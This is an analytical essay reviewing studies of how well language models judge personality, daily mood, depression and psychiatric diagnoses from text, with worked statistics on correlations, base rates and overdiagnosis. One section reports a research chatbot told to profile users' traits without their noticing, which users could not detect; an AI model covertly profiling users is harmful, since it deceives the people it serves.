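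Fine-tuning greatly improved agreement for conscientiousness and agreeableness, but the fine-tuned model showed no agreement for openness. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, did reach about .25 for openness. The fine-tuned results come from about 104 people held out for testing, so even the .72 has a margin of error, from about .61 to .80. Extraversion dropped from .39 to .17 between the two runs, although they used the same data and settings.

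Two earlier papers on the same interviews make it unlikely that GPT-5 mini was just a poor choice of model. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-5 mini. The highest correlation for any trait was .25, from GPT-4.1 mini on conscientiousness. Correlations were mostly below .06 when models were given the first 100 words of an interview, and up to .22 with the first 1,000. They were no higher with the full transcript.

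These weak scores were very stable. When GPT-4.1 mini scored the same interviews three times, agreement between runs was .81 for agreeableness, .97 for extraversion and 1.00 for conscientiousness. Different models also agreed fairly well, at .54 to .76 depending on the trait. A user who checked a chatbot's verdict by asking again, or by asking a second chatbot, would probably get a similar answer and feel reassured, even if the verdict had almost no relation to how they would describe themselves on a questionnaire.

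The models rated far too many interviewees as highly agreeable and conscientious. Peters and Matz had found the opposite with Facebook users, whom GPT rated as less agreeable and less conscientious than they rated themselves. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a German study in which six chatbots and ten people read self-descriptions by 70 people. The chatbots gave the writers higher scores for openness and self-esteem than the human readers did. So there doesn't seem to be a single correction, such as subtracting half a point, that would make chatbot scores comparable with questionnaire scores.

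### Why prompting did better on diaries than on interviews

One possible explanation is that processing damaged the text. For their December 2025 paper, Zhu and colleagues used a standard software package to remove punctuation and very common words from the transcripts. The package's usual list of common words includes "not", so "I am not nervous" could have reached the model as "nervous". Such changes would make the transcripts harder for any reader to judge. But in the 2026 study, GPT-5 mini received the interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions included, and its scores were no better.

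The number of models is another difference, since Wright and colleagues averaged seven and the interview study prompted one small one. Averaging can't account for much of the gap, though. If *k* models each correlate at *r* with the questionnaire and at *c* with one another, their average correlates with the questionnaire at

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)).

If seven models each correlate at *r* = .16 with the questionnaires and at *c* = .65 with one another, their average score correlates at .19 with the questionnaires. A *c* of .65 is typical for models on these interviews. Larger models might do better than GPT-5 mini, but nobody has published a test of that on these interviews.

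Zhu and colleagues suggest that the kind of text matters, and *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait gave more valid scores than generic prompts, because people's answers contained more information about the trait. An interview in which a firefighter describes a frightening call-out may contain more information about the event than about the firefighter's personality.

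However, the diarists had a generic prompt too, and the other sample had hardly any prompt. A better version of the explanation may be that two weeks of diaries cover many situations, so one bad day or unusual topic affects the score less. Facebook updates have the same advantage. This explanation fits the streams of thought less well, and no study has tested it by scoring both kinds of text from the same people.

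The short questionnaire is the easiest explanation to check with numbers. When a yardstick contains random error, even a perfect method can't agree with it perfectly. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would have been with an error-free yardstick by dividing:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(reliability of the yardstick).

Zhu and colleagues measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises as the items on a scale correlate more strongly with each other. Alpha ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. These values are low, but two-item scales often have a low alpha because their designers choose items that cover different sides of a trait.

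Correcting for a reliability of .693 raises prompted GPT-5 mini's correlation for conscientiousness from .158 to about .19 (.158 / √.693). Even a reliability of .43 would raise it only to .24. The correction barely changes correlations near zero, and it makes the negative one for extraversion slightly more negative. The fine-tuned model reached .72 against the same two conscientiousness items, so they can't have been too noisy to predict.

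None of these explanations accounts for the whole gap by itself. The most plausible is the kind of text, so the accuracy of a chatbot's verdict may depend heavily on which messages a user pastes in.

### What the trained model may have learned

The correction also makes the fine-tuned result look surprisingly good. Dividing .718 by √.693 gives .86, which would mean that the model had recovered nearly everything those two items measure reliably, from interviews that were often about injury, illness or work. The Facebook friends in Peters and Matz's study reached .30, a very large difference even allowing for a short questionnaire and a small sample.

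The fine-tuned model may have predicted personality scores partly by recognizing which study each participant came from. The interviews came from five studies: 254 people who had experienced an injury or traumatic event, 103 firefighters, 84 first-year college students, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis and 53 adults from the community, before the researchers excluded those with incomplete questionnaires. Each study had its own questions. The model saw only the participants' answers, but an answer about life in a fire station makes it fairly obvious which study it belongs to. If firefighters tended to give themselves higher conscientiousness scores than students did, a model could learn each group's typical score and predict scores quite well without distinguishing one firefighter from another.

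If a model recognised each person's group and gave everyone their group's average, its scores would reach a correlation equal to the square root of the share of the variation that lies between groups. Suppose half the participants came from groups with an average conscientiousness of 3.4 and the other half from groups with an average of 2.1. With an overall standard deviation of 1.30, a quarter of the variation would lie between the two halves, and recognising the group would be enough for a correlation of .50. Reaching .72 this way would require just over half of the variation to lie between groups, which is a lot. This shortcut could therefore explain part of the result more easily than all of it.

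A few details are consistent with this possibility. The average scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were 2.74 and 2.63, although people usually rate themselves above the midpoint of 3 on both. At least one group may have answered very differently from the others, or one of the original studies may have recorded answers differently. The correlation was highest for conscientiousness, whose scores varied most, and absent for openness, whose scores varied least.

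Zhu and colleagues trained the regression for one of the embedding models on samples of 82 to 414 people. For conscientiousness, the smallest sample gave the highest correlation, .58 compared with .48. This is odd because more examples should help a model learn subtle signs of a trait, but 82 people might be enough if the model is only learning five group averages.

Each of these details can also be explained without group recognition. Zhu and colleagues think that conscientiousness and agreeableness leave clearer traces in language, and they note that they never tuned the penalty in their regression, which may have worsened the results for larger samples. Openness is hard to predict by any method because its scores vary little and its scale is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues also warn that results from the pooled sample may not hold for any single population, and that all the results depend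 on one split of the data into training and test sets. Calculating correlations within each of the five groups would show whether group recognition contributed to the results, as would training on four groups and testing on the fifth. The design leaves that possibility open, but no one has yet shown that it happened.

Training generally seems to help. In Chawota and colleagues' large sample, scores agreed more closely with self-reports when the model was more sophisticated and more customised. Zero-shot scores did worst and fine-tuned scores best, although every method had some validity. When the researchers trained models to predict people's ratings of the written answers instead of the writers' self-reports, the average correlation was .83. Trained models can apparently learn to judge very well what a text expresses, so much of the remaining disagreement with questionnaires must come from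 the difference between what people express in a text and how they see themselves.

### When the model asks the questions

A chatbot can ask for information it lacks. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot and then fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. One version was told to work out the user's traits without the user noticing. A second was told to get to know the user as if they were meeting for the first time. The third had only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then scored each transcript three times.

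Personality scores correlated with the questionnaire at an average of .44 when the chatbot probed for traits, .22 when it tried to get acquainted with people, and .12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Telling people to hold a natural conversation, rather than to use the chatbot however they liked, made no significant difference.

GPT-4 is an old model, but the pattern will probably hold up better than the exact figures, because the same model scored all the transcripts and they differed in how much the user had revealed. The ordinary assistant is also the condition closest to a real chat history, in which someone has asked for a recipe, a cover letter and help with a spreadsheet. Many people have sent far more than fifteen messages, and a long history may well contain more personal material. But a model can't necessarily learn much about someone from a large number of messages about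 spreadsheets.

Users found the chatbot version that secretly assessed them about as natural as the version that was getting acquainted with them, and no less pleasant to talk to. This is encouraging for anyone designing a less tedious personality test, but it also means that users may have no way of noticing that a chatbot is profiling them.

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and much smaller test. Its 33 participants, mostly young and well educated, held 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then filled in the IPIP-50, a standard questionnaire with ten items for each trait. The correlations between scores based on the conversations and scores from the questionnaire were .58 for extraversion, .46 for openness, .44 for neuroticism, .42 for conscientiousness and .38 for agreeableness.

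These figures are close to what Peters and colleagues got when their chatbot probed for traits, which makes them more believable. The study had only 33 participants, though, so the true correlation behind the .38 could be anywhere between about .04 and .64.

The paper also describes the two methods as statistically equivalent for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism, but the evidence doesn't support this. The claim is based on *t*-tests that found no significant difference between the average scores. A test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference, as the researchers acknowledge for conscientiousness. More importantly, two methods can produce the same average and still disagree about every participant. If the chatbot scored half the participants 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, the averages would match even though every score was wrong.

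Participants rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. But the two sets of scores correlated at around .4, so the profiles must have disagreed quite often about the same person. Whether people feel a profile fits them is therefore a poor test of its accuracy.

In both studies, part of the agreement probably arises because people describe themselves the same way to the chatbot and on the questionnaire. Each of the 20 conversations began with a question aimed at one trait. For extraversion, the chatbot asked whether the person would prefer to be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, which is close to a questionnaire item with a space for comments. A person who thinks of themselves as an introvert will say so in both places, whether or not their friends would agree. In Matšenas and colleagues' study, everyone also did the chats first,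 so they had just practised describing themselves in 20 conversations. A chatbot that collects self-descriptions in this way can be a reasonable substitute for a questionnaire, but it offers much less of an independent view of the person.

### What a correlation means for one person

Correlations describe groups, but a user wants to know whether the verdict is right about them. Suppose a model rates someone above the median for extraversion. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the person is also above the median on the questionnaire is

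1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians.

The formula comes from a geometric argument. If both scores are put on a standard scale with a mean of 0, and the model's score is *X*, then the questionnaire score is *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*, where *Z* is everything about the questionnaire score that the model missed. If each person is plotted as a point, with *X* on one axis and *Z* on the other, the points form a round cloud, because *X* and *Z* are independent and equally spread out. The people whom the model rates above the median fill one half of the cloud. Those above the median on the questionnaire fill another half, rotated from the first by an angle of arccos(*r*). The two halves overlap by an angle of π − arccos(*r*), or π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing this by π, the angle of a half-circle, gives the formula.

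The last column of this table uses the same assumptions to show the range in which eight out of ten people whom the model places at the 84th percentile would fall on the questionnaire.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Chance of being in the upper half on the questionnaire, if the model says so | Likely questionnaire percentile for someone rated at the 84th |
|---|---|---|---|
| .12 | Chat with an ordinary assistant | 54% | 12th to 92nd |
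| .29 | Facebook updates | 59% | 17th to 94th |
| .42 | Symptom scores from video diaries | 64% | 23rd to 94th |
| .70 | Conscientiousness from interviews, fine-tuned model | 75% | 41st to 95th |

A correlation of .29 is only a little better than a coin toss for judging one person, even though it looks respectable in a journal. It can still be very useful to a researcher comparing thousands of people, because individual errors largely cancel out in group averages.

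The third column gives the average chance for everyone the model rates above the median, but the chance is higher for extreme ratings than for mild ones. At a correlation of .42, someone rated barely above the median is about as likely to score below it on the questionnaire as above it. Someone rated two standard deviations above, in roughly the top 2%, has an 82% chance of scoring in the upper half. So if a chatbot calls one user "slightly more introverted than average" and another "extremely introverted", the second is much more likely to score as more introverted than average on the questionnaire, even if the chatbot had the same amount of text for both.

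Users also tend to get scores for all five traits at once. If the traits were independent and the correlation for each were .42, the model would place a person in the correct half (upper or lower, judged by the person's own answers) on all five traits only about 11% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. At a correlation of .70, it would do so 23% of the time. Either way, most profiles would put the person in the wrong half on at least one trait.

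## How well models read moods and symptoms from text

Moods and symptoms can change overnight, so a model's reading of someone's diary from March may not match a questionnaire the person completes in April. That delay hardly matters for extraversion, which changes very slowly. Someone who asks a chatbot "am I depressed?" may want to know how they compare with other people, or whether they are worse than a month ago. A method that answers the first question well can still be useless for the second.

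### Differences between people and changes within one person

Suppose Ana and Ben rate how low they feel from 0 to 100 on four evenings, and a model rates the same thing from their diaries.

| Evening | Ana's own rating | Model's rating of Ana | Ben's own rating | Model's rating of Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
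| Thursday | 20 | 10 | 70 | 60 |

Across all eight pairs of ratings, the correlation is .96, because the model correctly rates Ben as feeling much worse than Ana. But within either person's ratings the correlation is zero, so the model's ratings don't show which evenings were bad.

Researchers avoid this trap by splitting every score into two parts:

score on a given day = the person's average + that day's departure from the average.

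The *between-person* correlation compares people's averages, and the *within-person* correlation compares the daily departures.

The difference is large in real data too. For *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) collected 7,680 short texts from 97 adolescents, who also rated their emotions, often several times a day. The researchers predicted these ratings from word counts, topics and scores by a GPT model. The predictions explained 11% to 38% of the variation in the pooled data, depending on the emotion, but an average of only 6% to 11% when assessed separately for each teenager. For negative mood overall, the share explained ranged from 0% to 41% across teenagers.

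People also reveal a bad mood in different ways. One teenager felt worse when writing about family, another when writing about work. Models trained separately for each person had a lower typical error but explained no more of the variation on average, probably because one person's texts provide too little training data.

A cue in someone's speech can sometimes track their stress from day to day without showing whether they are more stressed than other people. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 score daily voice recordings from 279 Korean call centre workers for 13 features, such as negative emotion and time pressure. Workers reported more stress on days when they talked about other people more than usual. But workers who generally talked about other people a lot were not clearly more stressed than their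 colleagues, so a chatbot that took such talk as a sign of a generally stressed person would be misusing the cue.

Negative emotion tracked stress at both levels. When a worker's negative emotion score was one standard deviation above their own average, their stress was about 0.7 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding the model's scores to background information, including personality and depression questionnaires, raised the share of the variation in daily stress explained from 13% to 30%. Adding conventional word counts instead raised it only to 17%. These are good results, but in two of the three daily recordings, workers had been asked directly to describe their stress over the past few hours.

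A method that tracks change would be useful in practice. According to *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), people whose depression does not improve stop filling in questionnaires sooner than people who get better, so the remaining data make patients look healthier than they are.

### Five kinds of symptom from one-minute diaries

Ringwald and colleagues tested models at both levels, and on much more than mood. They used the video diaries from which Wright and colleagues had earlier scored personality, with about fifteen one-minute entries from each of 108 adults. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored every transcript from 0 to 100 in five domains:

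- negative affectivity, or a tendency towards anxiety, sadness and other distress
- detachment, or withdrawal from people and from pleasure
- disinhibition, or acting on impulse
- antagonism, or hostile and callous behaviour
- anankastia, or rigid over-control

The prompt listed signs of the domain and told the model to respond as if it were the participant. The researchers then averaged the six scores and compared them with the participants' daily questionnaires.

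Between people, the correlation between the models' scores and self-report averaged .42, ranging from .32 to .61 across the domains. Within a person, it averaged .28, ranging from .20 to .43. The correlation was highest for negative affectivity at both levels. Each score correlated more strongly with the questionnaire scale for its own domain than with the scales for the other four, which is evidence that the models detected more than general distress.

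A correlation of .28 is weak for judging a single day. If the models rate today as worse than your average, your own answers will also show a worse day about 59% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. The correlation is low partly because a diary entry covers one event, while the questionnaire covers the whole day. A single day's score also contains errors that would partly cancel out over two weeks.

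Ringwald and colleagues point out that .42 is nearly identical to the usual agreement between people and their informants, and conclude that the models matched self-views as well as family, friends and clinicians do. I think this comparison makes the models look slightly better than they should. The .42 comes from a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying average, which removes some of the noise from having only two weeks of entries. Studies of informants usually report plain correlations. If the reported reliability of .70 for the models' scores applies to two-week averages, the plain correlation would be about .42 × √.70, or .35.

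### Why hostility and rigidity are harder to detect

Comparing the models' scores with clinical interview ratings is a tougher test. The correlation was .54 for negative affectivity, .32 for disinhibition and .28 for detachment, but below .15 for antagonism and anankastia.

The likely explanation is that people volunteer distress when they describe their day, but seldom hostility or rigidity. The diary instructions asked participants how they felt, so anxious people had a reason to mention anxiety. Someone who snapped at a colleague may instead describe the colleague as incompetent. Someone who spent the evening rewashing their partner's dishes may see this as having high standards, or may not mention it.

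The questionnaires offer some support for this. People who rated themselves high in antagonism also tended to report narcissism and impulsiveness, and the models' antagonism scores were more weakly linked to both. Participants apparently admitted things on the questionnaire that they left out of their diaries. Such omissions explain less about anankastia. The models' anankastia scores captured emotional constraint and rigid morality better than people's own answers did, but still failed to match the interviews.

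Ringwald and colleagues note that self-report failed on the same two domains as the models. They conclude that the mismatch comes from the methods in general, not from a particular weakness of language models. This is a fair answer to the charge that models are worse than questionnaires, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether they are hard to live with, since neither their diary nor their own answers would predict what an interviewer would conclude.

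The interviews also give reason to doubt that the models' scores measure distinct traits. The models' disinhibition scores correlated more strongly with interview-rated negative affectivity (.50) than with interview-rated disinhibition (.32). Their antagonism scores correlated at .36 with negative affectivity, and their anankastia scores at .30 with symptoms of depression and anxiety disorders. So a high score in any of these three domains may partly reflect distress.

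Disinhibition scores did not correlate significantly with harmful drinking or drug use (*r* = .18), which is surprising for a measure of impulsiveness. This may be because GPT-5 counted drinking alone when feeling low towards negative affectivity. When the researchers asked it to justify its ratings, it described such drinking as a way of avoiding bad feelings. That is a sensible reading, but the model gave its explanations after the ratings, and they may not describe how it arrived at its scores.

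### How well language reveals depression

Depression has by far the largest literature. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, reviewed 123 publications for a meta-analysis that later appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. Most of the studies classified people as depressed or not depressed and checked the results against a questionnaire cut-off or a clinical diagnosis. Most also used trained classifiers rather than chatbots. Across 43 studies, the pooled accuracy was 80%.

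That figure is probably optimistic for new data, because where a study had tested several models, the researchers used the best one. Accuracy can also look high because most people in a sample aren't depressed. One included study (de Hond, 2024) used emails from 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom had a depression diagnosis. The classifier was 92.5% accurate, while a program that always answered "not depressed" would have been about 97% accurate. The classifier detected only 13% of the depressed patients.

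Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of depressed people a method identifies and the share of other people it correctly classifies as not depressed. Guessing therefore gives 50%, however rare depression is. Balanced accuracy averaged 71% across the 16 studies for which it could be calculated.

The source of the text made a difference:

| Source of text | Studies | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
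|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical interviews | 18 | 84% | 81–88% |
| Messages and similar communication | 5 | 79% | 66–88% |
| Answers to open questions | 18 | 75% | 68–81% |
| Conversations with a therapist | 2 | 70% | 50–84% |

Fisher and colleagues suggest that direct questions about mood produce clearer signs of depression. This is plausible, but the estimates for messages and therapy are too imprecise to support a firm ranking. Text source explained about 14% of the variation between studies, but it was the only characteristic that significantly predicted accuracy when the researchers tested each one separately. Classifier type did not significantly predict accuracy, and newer transformer models and traditional methods both scored 81%.

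The meta-analysis left out studies based only on social media. In many of those, someone had read the posts and labelled the writer as depressed, and the researchers then tested whether a program could recover the label from the same posts. Success shows only that the program agrees with the labeller, who may have been wrong about the writer. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) restricted their review, *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, for a similar reason, arguing that weak labels had made earlier reviews unreliable.

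### When the text already describes the symptoms

An older experiment tests separately how well a model reads a text and how well it judges the writer's condition. Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining GPT-4's Schema of Depression Using Machine Behavior Analysis*, used paragraphs in which 955 people, mostly in the UK, answered the question "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" The writers also completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that covers the nine DSM symptoms of depression over the same two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. GPT-4 filled in the PHQ-9 from each paragraph, and two psychology experts did much the same for 209 of the paragraphs.

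| Comparison, 209 paragraphs | Correlation of total scores |
|---|---|
| One expert with the other | .83 |
| GPT-4 with the experts | .81 |
| GPT-4 with the writers | .70 |
| GPT-5 with the writers | .68 |
| The experts with the writers | .68 |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other. All of them agreed less with the writers, who knew things that they hadn't put in the paragraph. A stronger model can't recover information that isn't there, which is probably why the later GPT-5 did no better. (Ringwald and colleagues cite the agreement with self-report as .46, but that is closer to the average for single symptoms than to the figure for total scores.)

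Even .70 is high compared with most results from ordinary text. This is because the participants wrote a paragraph about whether they were depressed, then answered much the same question by ticking boxes, so the model mainly had to convert one answer into the other. With ordinary talk, the model has to infer symptoms from stories about other things, such as a team dinner or a late train.

In the same paragraphs, GPT-4's score for a symptom correlated with the writer's own score at .57 on average when GPT-4 judged that the writer had stated the symptom, and at .39 when it judged that the writer had not. Nearly all the paragraphs mentioned mood, but only 11% mentioned sleep and 5% appetite. GPT-4 inferred many of the missing symptoms from low mood and loss of interest, so its nine symptom scores could be based on only two or three things the person had written.

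The most serious gap concerned suicidal thoughts. On the questionnaire, 40% of the writers reported at least some thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, but GPT-4 gave a score above zero to only 12%. Its scores agreed well with the writers' when the text mentioned such thoughts (*r* = .75), but poorly when it didn't (*r* = .21). The human experts did no better overall. Neither a chatbot nor a psychologist should take the fact that a message doesn't mention suicide as evidence that the writer is safe.

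GPT-4 also underestimated severity. For fatigue, 35% of the writers chose the top score, and GPT-4 gave it to 0.4% of them. Correlation can be high despite such errors. A chatbot that ranks people correctly but scores the worst cases as mild will still falsely reassure those who most need help.

### Which figure applies to a chatbot user

How well a chatbot can judge a user's depression depends on what the user types. Someone who describes two weeks of low mood, poor sleep and lost interest, and then asks "am I depressed?", is in roughly the same position as Ganesan and colleagues' participants. For such users, the chatbot's estimates of symptom severity would probably correlate at about .70 with their own questionnaire answers. But most of that agreement comes from the chatbot repeating what users told it, and the correlation doesn't establish whether the symptoms amount to a disorder.

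Someone who pastes in a diary and asks what it reveals is closer to the participants in the video diary study. For general distress, the relevant correlation is the .61 for negative affectivity, which is surprisingly close to .70. But that result relied on about fifteen entries, a request to describe feelings, and the average of six models. One model with one entry would probably do worse. Correlations were lower for the other four domains, and the interview results give little reason to trust a model's answer about hostility or rigidity.

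An ordinary chat history probably contains even less useful material. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) covers conversations donated by 766 people in the US, UK and Canada, a quarter of whom scored at or above the usual cut-off for depression on a short questionnaire. An automated system labelled only 6,639 of the roughly 187,000 conversations, or one in 28, as being about mental health. A user who asks "based on everything you know about me, am I depressed?" is therefore asking for a judgement based mostly on conversations about other subjects.

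The within-person figure of .28 is the best guide to how well a model can tell whether someone is getting worse, though it covers day-to-day changes. A change that lasts for months may be easier to detect because a model could average many texts from each period, but none of these studies followed people long enough to show this.

Text seems more useful alongside a questionnaire than instead of one. In *A Novel Framework for Augmenting Rating Scale Tests with LLM-Scored Text Data*, Watson, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) combined a 19-item depression scale with a model's scores of an essay and twelve completed sentences from each of 693 Chinese secondary school students. Adding the text scores improved precision as much as adding about six average questions to the scale would have. The paper's summary gives a figure of up to sixteen, but that comes from simulated students, whose answers a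 language model wrote after being told how depressed each one was supposed to be.

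## How often a suggested diagnosis is right

### From a symptom score to a diagnosis

A model can estimate someone's score on a depression questionnaire correctly and still get the diagnosis wrong. On the PHQ-9, which GPT-4 filled in from people's paragraphs, two people can both score 15 out of 27 even though only one of them could qualify for a diagnosis of major depression. Suppose Carla and Dev each have five symptoms nearly every day, worth 3 points each. Carla's symptoms include low mood, while Dev's are poor sleep, fatigue, loss of appetite, trouble concentrating and restlessness. The DSM requires either low mood or a loss of interest for major depression, so Dev doesn't meet the criteria.

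Carla has enough symptoms for the diagnosis, but a clinician would still check how long they have lasted, whether they disrupt her life, and whether a medicine or past mania points to another explanation. These checks can only confirm the diagnosis, rule it out or replace it, so a model that skips them will tend to overdiagnose.

*MentalBench* (2026), a test of models' diagnostic ability, describes this combination of symptoms, duration, impairment, exclusions and look-alike disorders as a central difficulty of psychiatric diagnosis. Models seem particularly weak at exclusions. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), four chatbots rated possible diagnoses for a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), with 7 as the top rating. ChatGPT rated post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) 1.0 when the case mentioned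 no trauma, 3.3 when the patient had a history of physical trauma, and 5.1 when the trauma was sexual. Gemini's rating for PTSD rose from 1.0 to 6.0.

Some increase is reasonable because PTSD requires exposure to trauma. But it also requires symptoms that stem from the trauma, and the chatbots still rated OCD above 6 as the explanation for this patient's symptoms. They mostly added PTSD as a second diagnosis, whereas a clinician would have asked whether OCD alone was enough.

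### Textbook cases and decision trees

The clearest figures on overdiagnosis come from Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o diagnose patients from descriptions, known as vignettes, in *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a teaching book that lists the correct diagnoses for each patient. Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, puts the number of vignettes at 93. The researchers refined their prompts on some vignettes and used the rest for the final test.

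When asked directly, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 76.7% but a positive predictive value of only 40.4%. It found about three quarters of the listed diagnoses and made three wrong suggestions for every two correct ones. Sensitivity doesn't take wrong suggestions into account, so a model can score well on it by naming many disorders.

The researchers then made the models follow decision trees from the *DSM-5-TR Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, a professional guide to telling similar disorders apart. They converted each tree into yes-or-no questions about the vignette, and each answer determined which question came next. A much simplified tree for low mood might look like this:

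1. Does a drug or a medical condition explain the low mood? If so, diagnose that and stop.
2. Has the person ever had a manic episode? If so, switch to the tree for bipolar disorders.
3. Have they had at least five of the nine symptoms of depression for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, with significant distress or impairment? If so, diagnose major depression.
4. Has their mood been low on most days for at least two years? If so, diagnose persistent depressive disorder.
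5. Did the problem begin within three months of a stressful event? If so, consider an adjustment disorder. If not, stop without a diagnosis.

A model that answers freely can list major depression, persistent depressive disorder and an adjustment disorder together, because the same description partly fits all three. The decision tree makes the model choose among them, and it can also end with no diagnosis.

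GPT-4o's positive predictive value rose to 65.3% with the trees, while its sensitivity fell to 70.9%. The fall was not statistically significant for GPT-4o, but the trees significantly reduced sensitivity in four of the study's six comparisons. Some loss of sensitivity is to be expected, because a single wrong answer can send the model down the wrong branch. If a diagnosis depends on six answers and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it will reach the right diagnosis only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

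Building the trees also took expert work. Dolan reports that the models at first confused substance use with the side effects of medicines and misinterpreted terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them. The researchers had to reword the questions until the models interpreted them correctly. A user who types "what do I have?" doesn't have the benefit of these revised questions.

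*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 106 vignettes from the same book. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, were reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers also tried a second check that compared the suggested diagnoses in pairs to determine whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other better.

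| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity after the check | Positive predictive value after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .77 | .53 | .75 | .63 |
| GPT-4.1 | .75 | .57 | .73 | .64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .79 | .63 | .77 | .67 |
| o3-pro | .82 | .76 | .78 | .78 |

Overdiagnosis has become less severe. About six in ten of GPT-4o's suggested diagnoses were wrong when it was prompted directly, compared with about one in four of o3-pro's. Sensitivity barely changed, so the improvement came mainly from suggesting fewer wrong diagnoses. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

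The test was easier than ordinary use, though. The prompt told the models to leave out incorrect or merely possible diagnoses, an instruction few users would think to give. It also told them that every patient had at least one disorder. One vignette described a person with no disorder, and every model gave that person a diagnosis. Because the prompt had misinformed the models, this result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a healthy user.

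The book might also have been in the models' training data. To test this, the researchers gave the models the beginning of each vignette and asked for the next sentences. No model reproduced a sentence exactly, which makes simple memorisation unlikely.

Benchmarks with much higher scores often measure something easier. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,188 questions from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. On the diagnosis questions, where another language model graded answers by their similarity to the textbook's, GPT-5 scored 88% and a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90%. When the models had to assign each case exactly the right set of specific disorders, GPT-5 was right 45% of the time and Sonnet 33%.

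Exact matching is harsh, because one unnecessary label makes the entire answer wrong. But similarity scoring is too lenient for a user who needs to know whether they have bipolar disorder or major depression, which are treated differently. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) criticizes most earlier benchmarks for using social media posts or invented stories and often assigning only broad labels. A model could do well on those benchmarks by matching surface patterns, without learning to distinguish one disorder from another.

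### When the model has to gather the history

A textbook vignette already includes the history that a clinician would have to ask for. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could obtain that history itself. Psychiatrists played patients in text chats and revealed important facts only if the model built some trust and asked the right questions. The Google-led team compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a version trained on simulated interviews that an automated grader scored against a clinical checklist.

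Both versions had the same detailed clinical instructions. The original model typically took 8 turns before giving its diagnoses, and the trained one took 60. Independent psychiatrists read the transcripts and judged the list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 33% of the original model's conversations and 68% of the trained model's.

Flash-Lite is a small model, so a larger one might do better without special training. But a chatbot has less chance to gather a history when someone describes their symptoms in one message and asks for a verdict than it would over eight turns. Even when the trained model interviewed computer-simulated patients in a separate test, it left out at least one critical question in 61% of interviews.

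### What the base rate does to a positive verdict

Nearly everyone in a set of vignettes is ill, so these studies can't show how often a model would give a diagnosis to someone who doesn't need one. That depends on *specificity*, the share of people without a condition whom a method correctly clears. With sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, the positive predictive value is

(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

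The numerator is the share of all people who get a correct positive verdict, and the denominator is that share plus the share who get a false positive verdict.

GPT-4o achieved a sensitivity of about .77 on the vignettes. With that sensitivity and an assumed specificity of .90, a model that assessed 1,000 people, 500 of whom had the condition, would correctly flag 385 of them and wrongly flag 50 of the others, so 385 of its 435 positive verdicts (89%) would be right. If only 50 of the 1,000 had the condition, the model would correctly flag about 39 and wrongly flag 95, so only 29% of its positive verdicts would be right.

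| Base rate | Correct positives per 1,000 people | False positives per 1,000 people | Positive verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 154 | 80 | 66% |
| 5% | 39 | 95 | 29% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

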